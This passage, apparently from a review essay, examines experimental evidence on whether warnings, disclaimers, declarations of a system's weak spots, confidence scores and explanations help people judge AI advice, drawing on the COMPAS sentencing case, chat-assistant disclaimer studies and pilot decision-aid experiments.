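The court expected the cautions to help judges decide how much weight to give a score, but cited no test of whether they do. It relied on a law review article by Cecelia Klingele, who argued that people who don't know a tool's limits are likely to misuse it. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that knowing the limits is enough to make people use the tool well. Loomis's own case gave some reason to doubt that it is. The report on him already contained a Department of Corrections note that risk scores are not intended to determine whether an offender goes to prison, and the judge still cited the score when ruling out probation. The judge later said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, and the Supreme Court accepted this.

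Critics raised the problem immediately. A 2016 news item from the privacy group EPIC, *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks*, quotes the law professor Danielle Citron, who warned that people tend to rely on automated decisions "even when they suspect system malfunction". Katherine Freeman objected in a law journal that the court had offered only a series of "warning labels".

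One of the justices, Shirley Abrahamson, agreed with the result but would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record each time they considered it. A higher court could then have checked whether a judge had thought about the cautions. She also complained that the court didn't understand COMPAS. It had refused to let Northpointe file a brief about the tool's accuracy and history, and the justices then repeatedly asked lawyers for both sides how the tool worked but received few answers.

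### One caution tested online

Researchers later used the caution about minority offenders in an online experiment with 225 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Participants saw profiles of 40 real defendants from Broward County, which listed each defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. They predicted whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years, and earned a bonus if more than 65% of their predictions were right.

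| What each group of 75 people saw | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and caution | 53.5% |

The difference of 2.5 percentage points between the last two groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.149). When asked afterwards how they had used the scores, participants said they had ignored them, relied on them heavily or used them as a starting point, but they didn't mention the caution.

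This is weak evidence that the caution does nothing. The p-value implies that the result is compatible with anything from a loss of about one point to a gain of about six. The participants also saw only a one-sentence caution, while a Wisconsin judge receives five cautions and a list of forbidden uses.

Average accuracy is also an imprecise measure of a warning's effect. If the warning led people to reject ten wrong predictions and ten right ones, the average would stay the same despite the changed decisions. COMPAS alone was right 65.0% of the time, so most participants would have done better by following it more closely. A warning that made them more suspicious of it could have lowered their accuracy.

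### Anchoring

In a second experiment, the same researchers had participants judge the same 40 defendants but changed the COMPAS scores they saw. One group saw each score lowered by three points and the other saw it raised by three, within the limits of 0 and 10. The first group rated the defendants' risk at 3.88 on average, and the second rated it at 5.96. A difference of at most six points in the displayed scores therefore moved participants' own ratings by about two points.

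People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, even if the number is a poor guide. Psychologists call this anchoring. Legal training doesn't seem to prevent it. In a 2006 experiment by Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, legal professionals threw loaded dice before proposing a sentence for a shoplifter. They proposed about five months on average after a low roll and about eight after a high one.

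Nobody in the experiment with altered scores saw a warning, so it can't show whether a warning would weaken the anchor, but it does show why that is difficult. Someone who reads that a score of 8 may be wrong still sees the 8 on the screen and has to replace it with another number, and a general warning doesn't indicate whether the right one is 5 or 10. Anchoring also does harm only if the anchor is worse than the person's own judgement, and the real COMPAS scores were, on average, no worse.

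### The full warnings and people with jury experience

In *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) ran a larger test with 878 Americans who had jury experience. Participants considered 50 past cases, estimating the risk that the defendant would reoffend and deciding whether to grant bail (release until trial). The researchers knew whether each defendant had reoffended.

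Engel and Grgić-Hlača report that the court's warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence in those estimates. The warnings didn't change bail decisions or make participants better at identifying the defendants who reoffended over the next two years.

The researchers then tried to rule out several explanations. Rewriting the warnings in plain language, in case the legal language had confused people, gave essentially the same results. So did adding that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. In the main design, participants made a decision before they saw the prediction, which might have made them reluctant to change their minds. Removing that first decision did not change the effect on bail. Neither did including more defendants who had gone on to commit violent crimes, whose mistaken release would matter most.

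Telling participants how cases had turned out and paying them for being right had a small, weakly significant effect. When the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, participants became clearly less likely to follow the machine's advice, but they rejected it more often when it was closer to the truth. This is worse than distrusting all advice equally. A designer who measured only how often people overrode the machine would have considered the graphics a success.

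### How an estimate can change without changing the decision

A warning can change someone's estimate of the risk without changing the decision that depends on it. In a hypothetical example, a participant refuses bail whenever they think the risk of a new crime is above 50%, and a warning lowers every estimate by ten percentage points. An estimate of 80% becomes 70%, and the defendant stays in jail either way. The warning changes the decision only for defendants whose original estimates were between 50% and 60%.

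Even those changes may not help. If the original estimates were well calibrated, about 55 of every 100 defendants in that band would reoffend. Refusing bail to all 100 would be the correct prediction for 55 of them, and granting it would be correct for 45, so a warning that switched all 100 decisions from refusing to granting would add ten errors. To reduce errors, the warning would have to lower only the estimates that were too high, which requires information about the individual cases.

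An earlier experiment from the same group shows what a more useful message might contain. In *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) also used 50 defendants from Broward County, with their own prediction program, which was about as accurate as COMPAS. The program predicted that 18 of the 50 would reoffend, and 24 did. In three-quarters of its mistakes, it predicted no new crime for someone who went on to reoffend. These figures imply the following breakdown.

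| Program's prediction | Defendants | Wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Will commit another crime | 18 | 3 (17%) |
| Will not commit another crime | 32 | 9 (28%) |

With so few cases, the difference between 17% and 28% could be chance. If it held up in a larger sample, a developer could tell overseers to be more careful with predictions of no new crime. The court's caution about minority offenders instead gives readers a reason to doubt high scores. Most predictions of a new crime in these 50 cases were correct, so a reader who doubted them because of that caution would usually have been mistaken.

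Grgić-Hlača and colleagues also found that the program's advice had only a small effect on participants' predictions, mostly moving them toward predicting no new crime. Paying participants for correct answers did not make them more responsive to the advice, but paying them to follow it did. People like these show little overreliance for a warning to correct. A warning might do more for the radiologists in the mammogram experiment, many of whom followed wrong suggestions.

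### What these experiments can't show about judges

Lay participants have some advantages over judges as experimental subjects. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues explain that judges differ in whether they already use such tools, in the cases they know and in local attitudes to jail. Those differences could be mistaken for an effect of the advice. When researchers assign lay people to groups at random, they can more safely attribute a difference between the groups to what each group saw.

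But judges differ from the people in the online experiments in ways that could make a warning work better or worse. Judges know that their decisions affect real defendants and future victims, and some have to worry about re-election. They sometimes find out later that a person they released has reoffended, but they don't learn the outcome after every case. They also have a full report and hear from lawyers, whereas the people in the experiments read a short profile.

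An experienced judge might have some idea of which defendants COMPAS scores wrongly, and a general warning could prompt the judge to use that knowledge. The judge might also have stopped noticing the five cautions after seeing them so often. A one-session experiment with people who have never seen the cautions can't distinguish between these possibilities.

A risk score predicts new offences, but a sentence like the one in Loomis is also meant to punish and deter. A judge who ignores the score because the crime was serious may be acting properly, even if an experimenter would record a failure to use accurate advice. Measuring whether a warning improves sentences would first require agreement on what makes a sentence better.

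Researchers could still test warnings in real courts by randomly varying the wording from case to case. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, has already examined how judges use a different risk score. Ordinary court records, such as those on Virginia's sentencing recommendations, can show how judges respond to a score, but it is hard to separate the effect of a warning from other differences between cases using them.

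### Disclaimers in chat assistants

Far more people now see general warnings in chat assistants than in courtrooms. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports the most favourable result for such warnings, from a study of 400 people recruited online. About 100 saw ordinary advice from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and about 100 others saw the same advice with a disclaimer, which included a reminder to verify the information and a warning that the assistant might not know everything about their context.

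Each person answered two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the entrance test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The researchers deliberately made half of the LSAT advice wrong. The table covers the LSAT cases in which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| | No disclaimer | Disclaimer |
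|---|---|---|
| Switched to the advice when it was right | 66% | 71% |
| Switched to the advice when it was wrong | 56% | 44% |

The disclaimer seems to have made people more discriminating, which is surprising because it didn't identify which answers were wrong. The ratio of the first row to the second rose from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). Perhaps the reminder to verify prompted people to reread the argument, although they spent hardly any extra time on it. The disclaimer also had a useful effect on confidence, in that people who had switched to a wrong answer gained less confidence than people who had switched to a right one.

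Even so, the final answers were not significantly more accurate. Participants working alone had been right only 36% of the time, so those who rejected a wrong answer from the assistant often kept a wrong one of their own. Bo and colleagues suggest that this may still be better for a student who is trying to learn, but for the hospital in the wrist example, either wrong answer would count as a mistake.

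With the jars, the disclaimer made people move less towards the assistant's number overall, but it didn't significantly improve the ratio. The share of people who almost completely adopted the number fell from 32% to 21% when the advice was bad, and from 47% to 39% when it was good. The second fall could be due to chance, but the pattern looks more like general caution than an ability to spot bad advice.

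The LSAT result needs repeating before a company relies on it. It rests on two questions and was the only significant result among 12 comparisons of this ratio. There were 12 because the researchers also tested two other ways of presenting advice and counted reliance on the jars in three ways. If none of the changes had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would be about a 46% chance of at least one such result. The comparisons overlap, so that figure is a rough guide. Bo and colleagues cite an earlier classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' reliance on incorrect guidance, which makes the result somewhat more believable.

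The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites the experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. The LSAT results support a milder conclusion, since people there did behave differently. The review's description better fits the participants with jury experience, whose estimates changed but whose decisions did not.

The effect may fade with repetition. Participants in the experiment saw the disclaimer four times, while a regular user of a chat assistant could see the same line every day for years. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people learn to ignore warnings that usually turn out to be unnecessary. They suggest that disclaimers may work best for new or occasional users, or when shown only if error rates are particularly high. The second suggestion would require the developer to know when the assistant is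 likely to fail, so the message would no longer be a purely general warning.

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, argues that users already overlook disclaimers, but the evidence is weak. In an exploratory survey, 52 people read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI. Some passages had no disclaimer, and others had one in small or bold type at the end or in a banner at the top. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much people said it had influenced them. However, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was none, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so most of the bold version's rating can't have come from reading the warning.

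One of Todkar's respondents said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in its answers. If many users reacted this way, a general warning could increase overreliance. One comment doesn't show how common the reaction is, and because the survey collected ratings rather than decisions, it doesn't show whether the respondent would have acted on bad advice.

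## Do descriptions of specific weak spots improve decisions?

Researchers have tested subgroup declarations (descriptions of a system's weak spots) mainly with people recruited online for short tasks. Participants who saw these descriptions often did better than participants with no AI. It is less clear that they did better than those who saw the AI's answers without descriptions.

### Fake reviews, satellite images and birds

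Cabrera and colleagues ran the most direct test, with 225 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person did one of three tasks: judging whether hotel reviews were fake, sorting satellite images into ten classes, or identifying birds from ten species. For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the same AI's answers with descriptions of its weak spots.

Each participant judged 30 cases. The researchers had set the AI's answers in advance so that it was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases (95%), two of five cases in one weak group (40%) and one of five in another (20%).

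| Task | AI right 40% of the time | AI right 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | Reviews of fewer than 50 words | Reviews with more than three exclamation marks |
| Satellite images | Clouds and glaciers | Meadows and golf courses |
| Birds | Cactus wrens and house wrens | Red-bellied and red-headed woodpeckers |

A description appeared only beside the ten weak cases. For reviews, it gave the AI's accuracy on that type of review. For images and birds, it named two classes that the AI often confused.

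People with the AI and the descriptions were more accurate than people working alone on two of the three tasks. The gain was about 14 percentage points for reviews (95% confidence interval 6 to 22) and about 8 points for birds (0 to 16). The difference for satellite images was not significant. People working alone already got about 90% of those right, so they had little to gain from an AI that was right on 22 of 30 cases.

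### With and without the descriptions

Those gains combine the effect of the AI's answers with the effect of the descriptions. Comparing the two groups that saw the AI's answers separates these effects, and the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any of the three tasks. But with about 25 people in each group, the margin of error was roughly eight points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a five-point gain from the descriptions.

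The woodpeckers provide the best evidence that a description helped people correct the AI. People working alone and people with the description both identified significantly more woodpeckers than people who saw only the AI's answers. The AI's mistakes had misled people who could otherwise tell the two species apart, and the description at least partly prevented this. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference between the three groups of people (p = 0.002), even though the researchers examined six weak groups. They found no significant differences in the other five.

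Cabrera and colleagues attribute much of the overall gain to ordinary cases, where they argue people relied on the AI more because the descriptions presented its errors as confined to a few recognisable groups. The results suggest this but don't establish it. Compared with people working alone on ordinary reviews, people with only the AI's answers scored about 13.5 points higher, and people who also had descriptions scored about 20.5 points higher. On ordinary satellite images, the gains were 4.5 and 5.5 points. None of the differences between the two AI groups on ordinary cases was significant.

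### Why the review descriptions did so little

A review is either genuine or fake, so if the AI is wrong about 80% of reviews with many exclamation marks, the best response to those reviews is to give the opposite answer to the AI's. The table shows how accurate different ways of using the AI would have been, assuming that people working alone are right about 56% of every type of review, their overall accuracy.

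| What the participant does | Correct answers out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Decides alone on every review | 16.8 |
| Accepts every AI answer | 22 |
| Accepts ordinary answers, decides alone on the ten weak cases | 24.6 |
| Accepts ordinary answers, reverses the ten weak ones | 26 |
| Average participant with descriptions | About 21 |

People who saw descriptions therefore did slightly worse than if they had accepted every answer. Cabrera and colleagues suspect that participants didn't know what to do once they doubted an answer, although the researchers had tried to write descriptions that people could act on. The woodpecker description was easier to use because it named both species, which gave people an alternative answer. But the wren description also named both species and had no significant effect, so the lack of an alternative can't be the whole explanation.

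The review task is also unrealistic because a developer who found that a real system was wrong 80% of the time on a two-way choice for some group of cases would reverse its answers for that group. A weak spot that remains after testing is more likely to resemble the plaster group in the wrist example, where the system is right half of the time and reversing its recommendations would not improve accuracy.

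### An AI described as 90% accurate

The researchers told both AI groups that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on only 73.3% of the 30 cases. They wanted to imitate a system good enough to use. To make the figure true with the same 10 cases from the AI's weak spots, they would have needed 120 ordinary cases instead of 20, and each participant would have had to judge 130 cases.

Weak cases made up a third of the shorter test, but would have made up one in 13 cases for an AI that was really 90% accurate. Any improvement on weak cases therefore raised overall accuracy more than four times as much as it would have in the longer test.

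Cabrera and colleagues argue that the false figure shouldn't affect the comparison between the AI groups because both received it, but only one group received descriptions that partly corrected it. If that group did do better, some of the improvement could have come from learning that the AI was worse than advertised. A third AI group, told the true figure of 73%, would have helped to separate this effect from the effect of knowing the AI's specific weak spots.

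The descriptions made no significant difference to how much participants said they trusted the AI, how helpful they found it or whether they would use it again. Most people in both groups viewed the AI favourably. A hospital that asked its radiologists whether they liked a declaration would therefore learn little about whether it improved their decisions.

### Weak spots that are easy to learn

Some weak spots take a few words to describe, while others would take a page. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Beyond Accuracy* using an error boundary, which separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. They call a boundary parsimonious if it is simple to describe, and stochastic if the description separates right from wrong only some of the time. "Always wrong for wrists in plaster" describes a parsimonious and predictable boundary, while "wrong for half of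 wrists in plaster, and occasionally for others" describes one that is parsimonious but stochastic.

The researchers tested how well people learn such boundaries from experience, without any declaration. Workers on Mechanical Turk played a game set on a factory line, where an AI called Marvin judged whether objects were defective. A worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to get the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and pressing the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The researchers generated the rule for what counted as defective at random, so workers couldn't use any knowledge of their own and could only learn when to trust Marvin.

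In one game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. One worker learned to distrust small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones. After learning about those, she made another mistake on a red one. She needed about half of the game, some 45 objects, to consistently distrust small circles of any colour. She could have learned the full pattern at the start from a one-line declaration.

Workers scored higher when Marvin erred on one combination of features, such as red squares, than when it erred on two, such as red squares and small circles. They generally scored lower when the objects had more visible features, because they had more possible patterns to consider. X-rays have far more features than coloured shapes, so a radiologist would probably find it harder to spot a pattern in a system's errors unaided.

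The predictability of Marvin's errors also mattered. When they all fell within one class of objects, workers' decisions improved over time, even if Marvin was wrong about only 70% or 85% of that class. When Marvin was wrong about 85% of the class and 15% of everything else, only about half of the workers chose the best action, and that share barely rose over time. Bansal and colleagues conclude that scattered errors make a boundary hard to learn. The payments could also explain the result. Accepting an answer outside the class earned 4 cents when Marvin made no errors there, but an average of only 1 cent when it was wrong 15% of the time (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so workers who pressed the button every time gave up very little.

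The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers in each condition to remove people who weren't taking the game seriously. Some of the discarded workers may have been trying and failing to learn, so the results could make learning look easier than it is.

Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers sometimes choose a slightly less accurate model if its errors are easier to predict. Suppose the hospital could replace the wrist system, which is right 90 times out of 100, with a rival that is right 92 times but whose errors follow no pattern. If the radiologist decides alone on wrists in plaster and accepts the old system's other recommendations, she gets 93.2 cases right, more than the rival's 92. If the recommendation on the screen sways her as much as it did the mammogram readers, she gets only about 90.5 right, and the hospital should buy the rival. The advice therefore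 depends on whether people can act on what they know about the errors. Few experiments have addressed this. Seven years after *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) still describes research comparing different patterns of AI error as scarce.

### A landing computer that failed in certain weather

Overseers may also recognise a weak spot if they see the conditions in which the system is working. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) asked online participants to play the commander of a spacecraft in orbit around Mars. For each of ten proposed landings, participants looked at six charts of a probe's route to the surface and decided whether to go ahead. They then saw a computer's recommendation and could change their minds.

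The computer was always right for 90 of the participants. For another 90, it was right 60% of the time and failed in particular weather, but nobody told them this. Some participants saw only the charts. Others first saw the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some of those who saw this information also had to answer questions about it.

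Participants who saw the context were significantly less likely to agree with the computer when it was wrong. Their rate of agreement in these cases fell towards 40%, though ideally it would have been zero. They also tended to agree more often when the computer was correct, so they weren't simply becoming more suspicious. However, the context made the task more demanding, and participants reported greater effort.

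Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the computer's limits better. They don't report asking participants when the computer failed, so it's unclear whether anyone connected the failures with the weather. Each participant saw only four wrong recommendations, and the worker in Marvin's game needed far more examples to learn a simpler pattern.

Participants may instead have become better at judging the landings themselves. Knowing about a dust storm would help someone reject a dangerous landing even without a computer. The computer also told participants with context, but not those without it, whether it considered the conditions risky or safe. That assessment was always right, even when the final recommendation was wrong. Someone who learned that conditions were risky therefore had a good reason to question a recommendation to land, even without knowing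 the computer's record in bad weather.

The result still suggests that a declaration would be more useful if it gave radiologists the information needed to judge the case as well as a reason to doubt the recommendation. For example, a hospital that warns about plaster casts could show the cast prominently on the screen or say when a nurse's note is available.

### Letting people write their own rules

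Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used worked examples to train people to recognise a system's weak spots before they started using it. Participants answered questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. The 11 topics included football, politics and music.

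The training had nine questions. After each one, participants saw the correct answer and the AI's answer, then two contrasting examples and a list of words typical of the topic. They wrote down what they had learned about when to trust the AI and could consult these notes during the test. For each test question, they could answer it themselves or press a button to let the AI answer, but they could not see the AI's answer before choosing.

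Half of the 50 trained participants drew accurate lessons about the AI, such as that it was good at questions about musicians. Others wrote rules that were irrelevant or too broad, such as "AI is good at people". The participants with accurate lessons scored 62.8 on a 100-point measure of how closely their answers matched the correct ones, compared with 53.5 for those with inaccurate lessons. The lessons may not have caused this difference, since careful readers may be better at both finding patterns and answering questions.

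The trained group as a whole scored 58.2, and an untrained group scored 57.6. This comparison may understate the benefit of training, because only the untrained group could see the AI's answers before deciding whether to use them. The researchers hid the answers from the trained group to test what people had learned about the AI.

People also didn't always follow the right rule when they knew it. Participants with accurate lessons scored 53.4 on the questions they handed to the AI. The AI scored 46.7 on all the questions, so their choices of when to use it were not much better than picking at random. They scored 73.9 on the questions they kept for themselves. One reason they chose poorly may be that pressing the button took less effort than finding an answer in the passage.

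### Teaching people rules written by software

Since half of the participants had failed to find the right lesson, a later team wrote the lessons for them. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, developed software that searches for groups of cases where people use an AI badly. It starts with records of how people perform alone and when they choose to rely on the AI. For each group of similar cases, it calculates

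gain = errors people make now − errors they would make by following a rule,

where the rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. This is more useful to an overseer than a search for the AI's errors alone. If the radiologist already decides alone on wrists in plaster, a rule telling her to do so has a gain of zero, however bad the system is at reading them. If she currently accepts all 16 recommendations, the rule reduces her expected errors from 8 to 4.8. The software may also find that people reject good advice, in which case the rule is to accept it.

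A language model then describes each group in words, using examples from inside and outside it. The software looks for counterexamples and prompts the model to revise the description. The model first described one group of road images as highways at night in various weather. After the software found a similar image outside the group that was full of cars, the model added that the road was uncongested.

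In the teaching stage, people judge an example from each group, learn whether they and the AI were right, and then read the rule, the description and the accuracy of people and the AI on the whole group. They can also look through more examples. At the end, they repeat the lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the method on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs taken from cars, with about 50 people in each version of the test. In the other, people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model.

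| | Traffic lights: correct | Quiz: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person with AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Person with AI, after learning the rules | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Person with AI, rules shown on screen | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| Person with AI, rules taught and shown on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |

For traffic lights, training raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points (p = 0.042), and people with training did better than the AI alone. They took 5.9 seconds per image, compared with 7.8 seconds without training. Showing the rules during the task did not significantly improve accuracy, with or without training.

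Everyone who used the AI had already seen a card with its accuracy on several groups of images, including 62% for images with one to four traffic lights and 90% for images with more than five. The 5.4 points are therefore how much more teaching people about weak spots helped than giving them a list. But the list was partly unusable, because participants had to know how many lights an image contained to tell which group it belonged to, and they needed the AI's help to see that. A declaration should name something the overseer can recognise without already knowing the answer, such as a plaster cast.

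It is also uncertain whether the rules themselves improved accuracy. Other participants practised on examples with feedback but did not see the rules or descriptions, and their examples came from groups that different software had found. They got 80.4% right, which was not significantly better than participants with no training. This suggests to Mozannar and colleagues that practice alone wasn't enough. But the two sets of trained participants were only 2.2 points apart, with a standard error of about 1.9 points, so practice may account for much of the gain.

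Training made no difference to quiz results. People working alone were about 20 points less accurate than GPT-3.5, so there were probably few groups of questions where they could improve on its answers. Each answer also came with a one-sentence explanation from GPT-3.5, and many of these already expressed doubt, for example because a question didn't specify which president it was about. Showing rules on the screen seemed to lower accuracy by about five points and add six seconds per question, though the drop in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.10 after correction for multiple tests). With a newer and more accurate language model, such participants would have even fewer errors they could correct.

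### Telling people or letting them find out

People can learn about a weak spot from experience only if they see enough failures and know that they were failures. The wrist system makes about one mistake a week on patients in plaster. Suppose the radiologist hears about one in four of these mistakes because the patient returns to the hospital. If she needs to hear of three before she suspects plaster, she will take about 12 weeks to learn what she could have read in a declaration on the first day, and the system will have made about 12 mistakes by then. If the weakness affected only patients with a metal plate in the wrist, who make up one in 1,000 patients, she would see such a patient about once every 80 weeks and would probably never notice the pattern.

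However, people can discover common and simple patterns themselves. In the bird task, a participant who saw no descriptions worked out that the AI usually recognised the main type of bird but could confuse similar species, which caused its errors in both weak groups. Declaring that weakness would have added little for this person after the first few cases.

Experience also seems to make declarations more effective. In Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy of people who saw descriptions rose by about 18 percentage points between the first and last review, and by about 9 points between the first and last bird. On reviews, they started out about as accurate as people who saw only the AI's answers and became more accurate than them later. These analyses were exploratory, so another experiment would have to confirm them, but they suggest that people need practice using a description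 as well as time to read it.

Seeing a system perform can also override what people have read about it. In their 2021 paper, Mozannar and colleagues cite research by Yin and colleagues in which a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect diminished quickly once they saw how the model performed. A hospital could lose the benefit of a correct declaration if the system correctly reads the first few wrists in plaster that a radiologist sees. If its true accuracy on these wrists is 50%, the first three recommendations have a one in eight chance of all being right. Training on past cases could avoid this, because the hospital can choose examples that show both failures and successes.

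General knowledge about how a system works is a poor substitute for either. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote job application letters with an assistant that occasionally suggested ungrammatical text. Some had read what the assistant did, and others had read how it worked. The second group understood it better and found it more usable, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Perhaps the explanation made the assistant seem more competent. A hospital could make the same mistake if it taught its radiologists how neural networks read images but never mentioned plaster.

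The experiments on birds, Marvin, Mars landings and traffic lights all used people recruited online, and none tested professionals on their own work. A declaration that plaster hides fractures may tell a radiologist nothing new. But she can do more with a declaration than someone looking at a blurred photograph, because she can order another view or examine the patient.

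## Do doubts attached to a single recommendation help the overseer?

The radiologist learns from a subgroup declaration that the system is wrong about half of the wrists in plaster, but she still has to work out which half. A doubt attached to a single recommendation could help her. It might be a confidence score, an explanation she can inspect for weak points, a written criticism, or a blank where the system has withheld its advice. Only the written criticism is a case declaration in the full sense, because it identifies something that may be wrong.

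Any of these could lead the radiologist to accept fewer wrong recommendations. That wouldn't prove she had become better at finding errors, since she could also accept fewer by trusting the system less. Suppose the system recommends discharge for 100 patients, correctly for 90 of them, and she keeps in hospital every patient whose recommendation she rejects. The table compares two invented messages that have the same effect on how many wrong recommendations she accepts.

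| | Right recommendations accepted (of 90) | Wrong recommendations accepted (of 10) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 81 | 8 | 83 |
| Message that lowers her trust | 63 | 5 | 68 |
| Message that helps her find errors | 81 | 5 | 86 |

A researcher who counted only accepted errors would rate the two messages equally, although one of them costs the hospital 15 correct decisions.

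### Pilots and a changing confidence score

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested 30 instructor pilots in a moving flight simulator. Ice on an aircraft can make it stall, meaning the wings stop producing enough lift. Each pilot flew 28 approaches with a decision aid, based on a neural network, that helped them detect and handle icing. Half of them knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half saw a continually updated display of the aid's confidence in its own performance.

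Pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working.

The comparison is useful because both groups knew that the aid could fail, but only the second group also had information about the flight in progress. A general loss of trust does not easily explain the reversals, since the pilots were reacting to signs that a particular response had failed. But pilots can see such signs during the flight, while the radiologist may hear nothing until the patient comes back a week later. The size of the benefit is also uncertain because each group had only 15 pilots.

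A related experiment suggests that the form of the advice affects how much harm a wrong answer does. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, 27 pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display, which describes the problem, and nine had a command display, which gives the action to take. Accurate information from either display improved the pilots' handling of the ice. When the information was inaccurate, they did worse than pilots with no aid, especially with command displays. "Discharge the patient" is also a command, so the system's errors might do less harm if the screen showed "no fracture visible, scaphoid hidden by cast" and left the action to the radiologist.

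Language models can express confidence in words. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced overreliance when people were looking for information. As with the two messages in the table, the value of that reduction depends on how many right answers people stopped accepting along with the wrong ones.

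### Explanations against a plain confidence score

Many researchers have hoped that an explanation would expose a bad recommendation because its reasoning would look wrong. Early experiments seemed encouraging, but they usually involved an AI far more accurate than the people using it. In one, people spotted fake reviews 51% of the time alone and about 75% of the time with an AI that was right 87% of the time. In that situation, anything that persuades people to copy the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they can't tell its good answers from its bad ones.

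In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) removed this advantage by choosing cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews the same way, and answering LSAT questions. About 100 people completed each version of each task. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and several more also saw an explanation. The explanation was highlighted text supporting the AI's answer for reviews, and an argument of one or two sentences for LSAT questions.

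On beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, and the AI was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time. Adding an explanation gave 88%, and explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy in the other two tasks either.

On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation of the AI's answer tended to be more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These two effects nearly cancelled out in the overall figures, but the researchers could see them because they reported accuracy separately for right and wrong recommendations. The explanations had made people more likely to agree with the AI whatever it recommended, without making them better at detecting its errors.

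For book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people working alone got those reviews right, so the AI's mistakes may have been obvious enough to make participants wary.

An explanation can mislead. The AI rated one book review positive, with 62.7% confidence, but the review began with praise and ended with criticism. Someone who saw only the praise highlighted could easily have stopped reading there. The LSAT arguments posed a different problem. The researchers wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the same tone and at the same length as those for right answers, so readers couldn't recognise a wrong answer by its clumsy defence. They had to find the flaw in the argument, which is the skill the LSAT question already tested.

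### Why the confidence score may have been enough

The AI was wrong about eight of the 50 beer reviews, and seven of those eight were among the 25 on which it was least confident. Someone who accepted the 25 more confident recommendations would get 24 right. If they decided alone on the other 25 and were right 82% of the time, they would get another 20.5, for a total of 44.5, or 89%. People who saw the confidence score also got 89%. The match may be a coincidence, because the reviews that made the AI uncertain were probably harder for people too. Still, the calculation shows that an explanation can add little to a good confidence score when the person is only slightly better than the AI on the uncertain cases.

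The experiment can't establish how much the score itself contributed, though, because no group saw recommendations without it. The researchers had also corrected the scores beforehand because the originals were badly calibrated, so a hospital whose system displayed "90%" beside every discharge could not expect the same result.

Bansal and colleagues also tried something closer to a case declaration. When the AI was less confident, the display highlighted the best evidence against its answer as well as for it. In the book review above, this meant highlighting the unhappy ending. People agreed with the AI less often on these uncertain cases, as the researchers had hoped, but they weren't significantly more accurate overall. Of the 25 uncertain recommendations in each set of reviews, 18 were right, so a reader who became more doubtful of all of them would mostly be doubting good advice. A reader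 who doubted a wrong recommendation still had to find the correct answer.

Participants still liked the extra information. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw highlights chosen by a person in this way found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence.

### Critics that look for flaws in a summary

A written criticism points out a possible flaw that the overseer would have to find alone if given only an explanation. This helps if checking a flaw is easier than finding it. For example, a programmer may need an hour to find a bug but only a minute to confirm it once somebody has pointed to the line.

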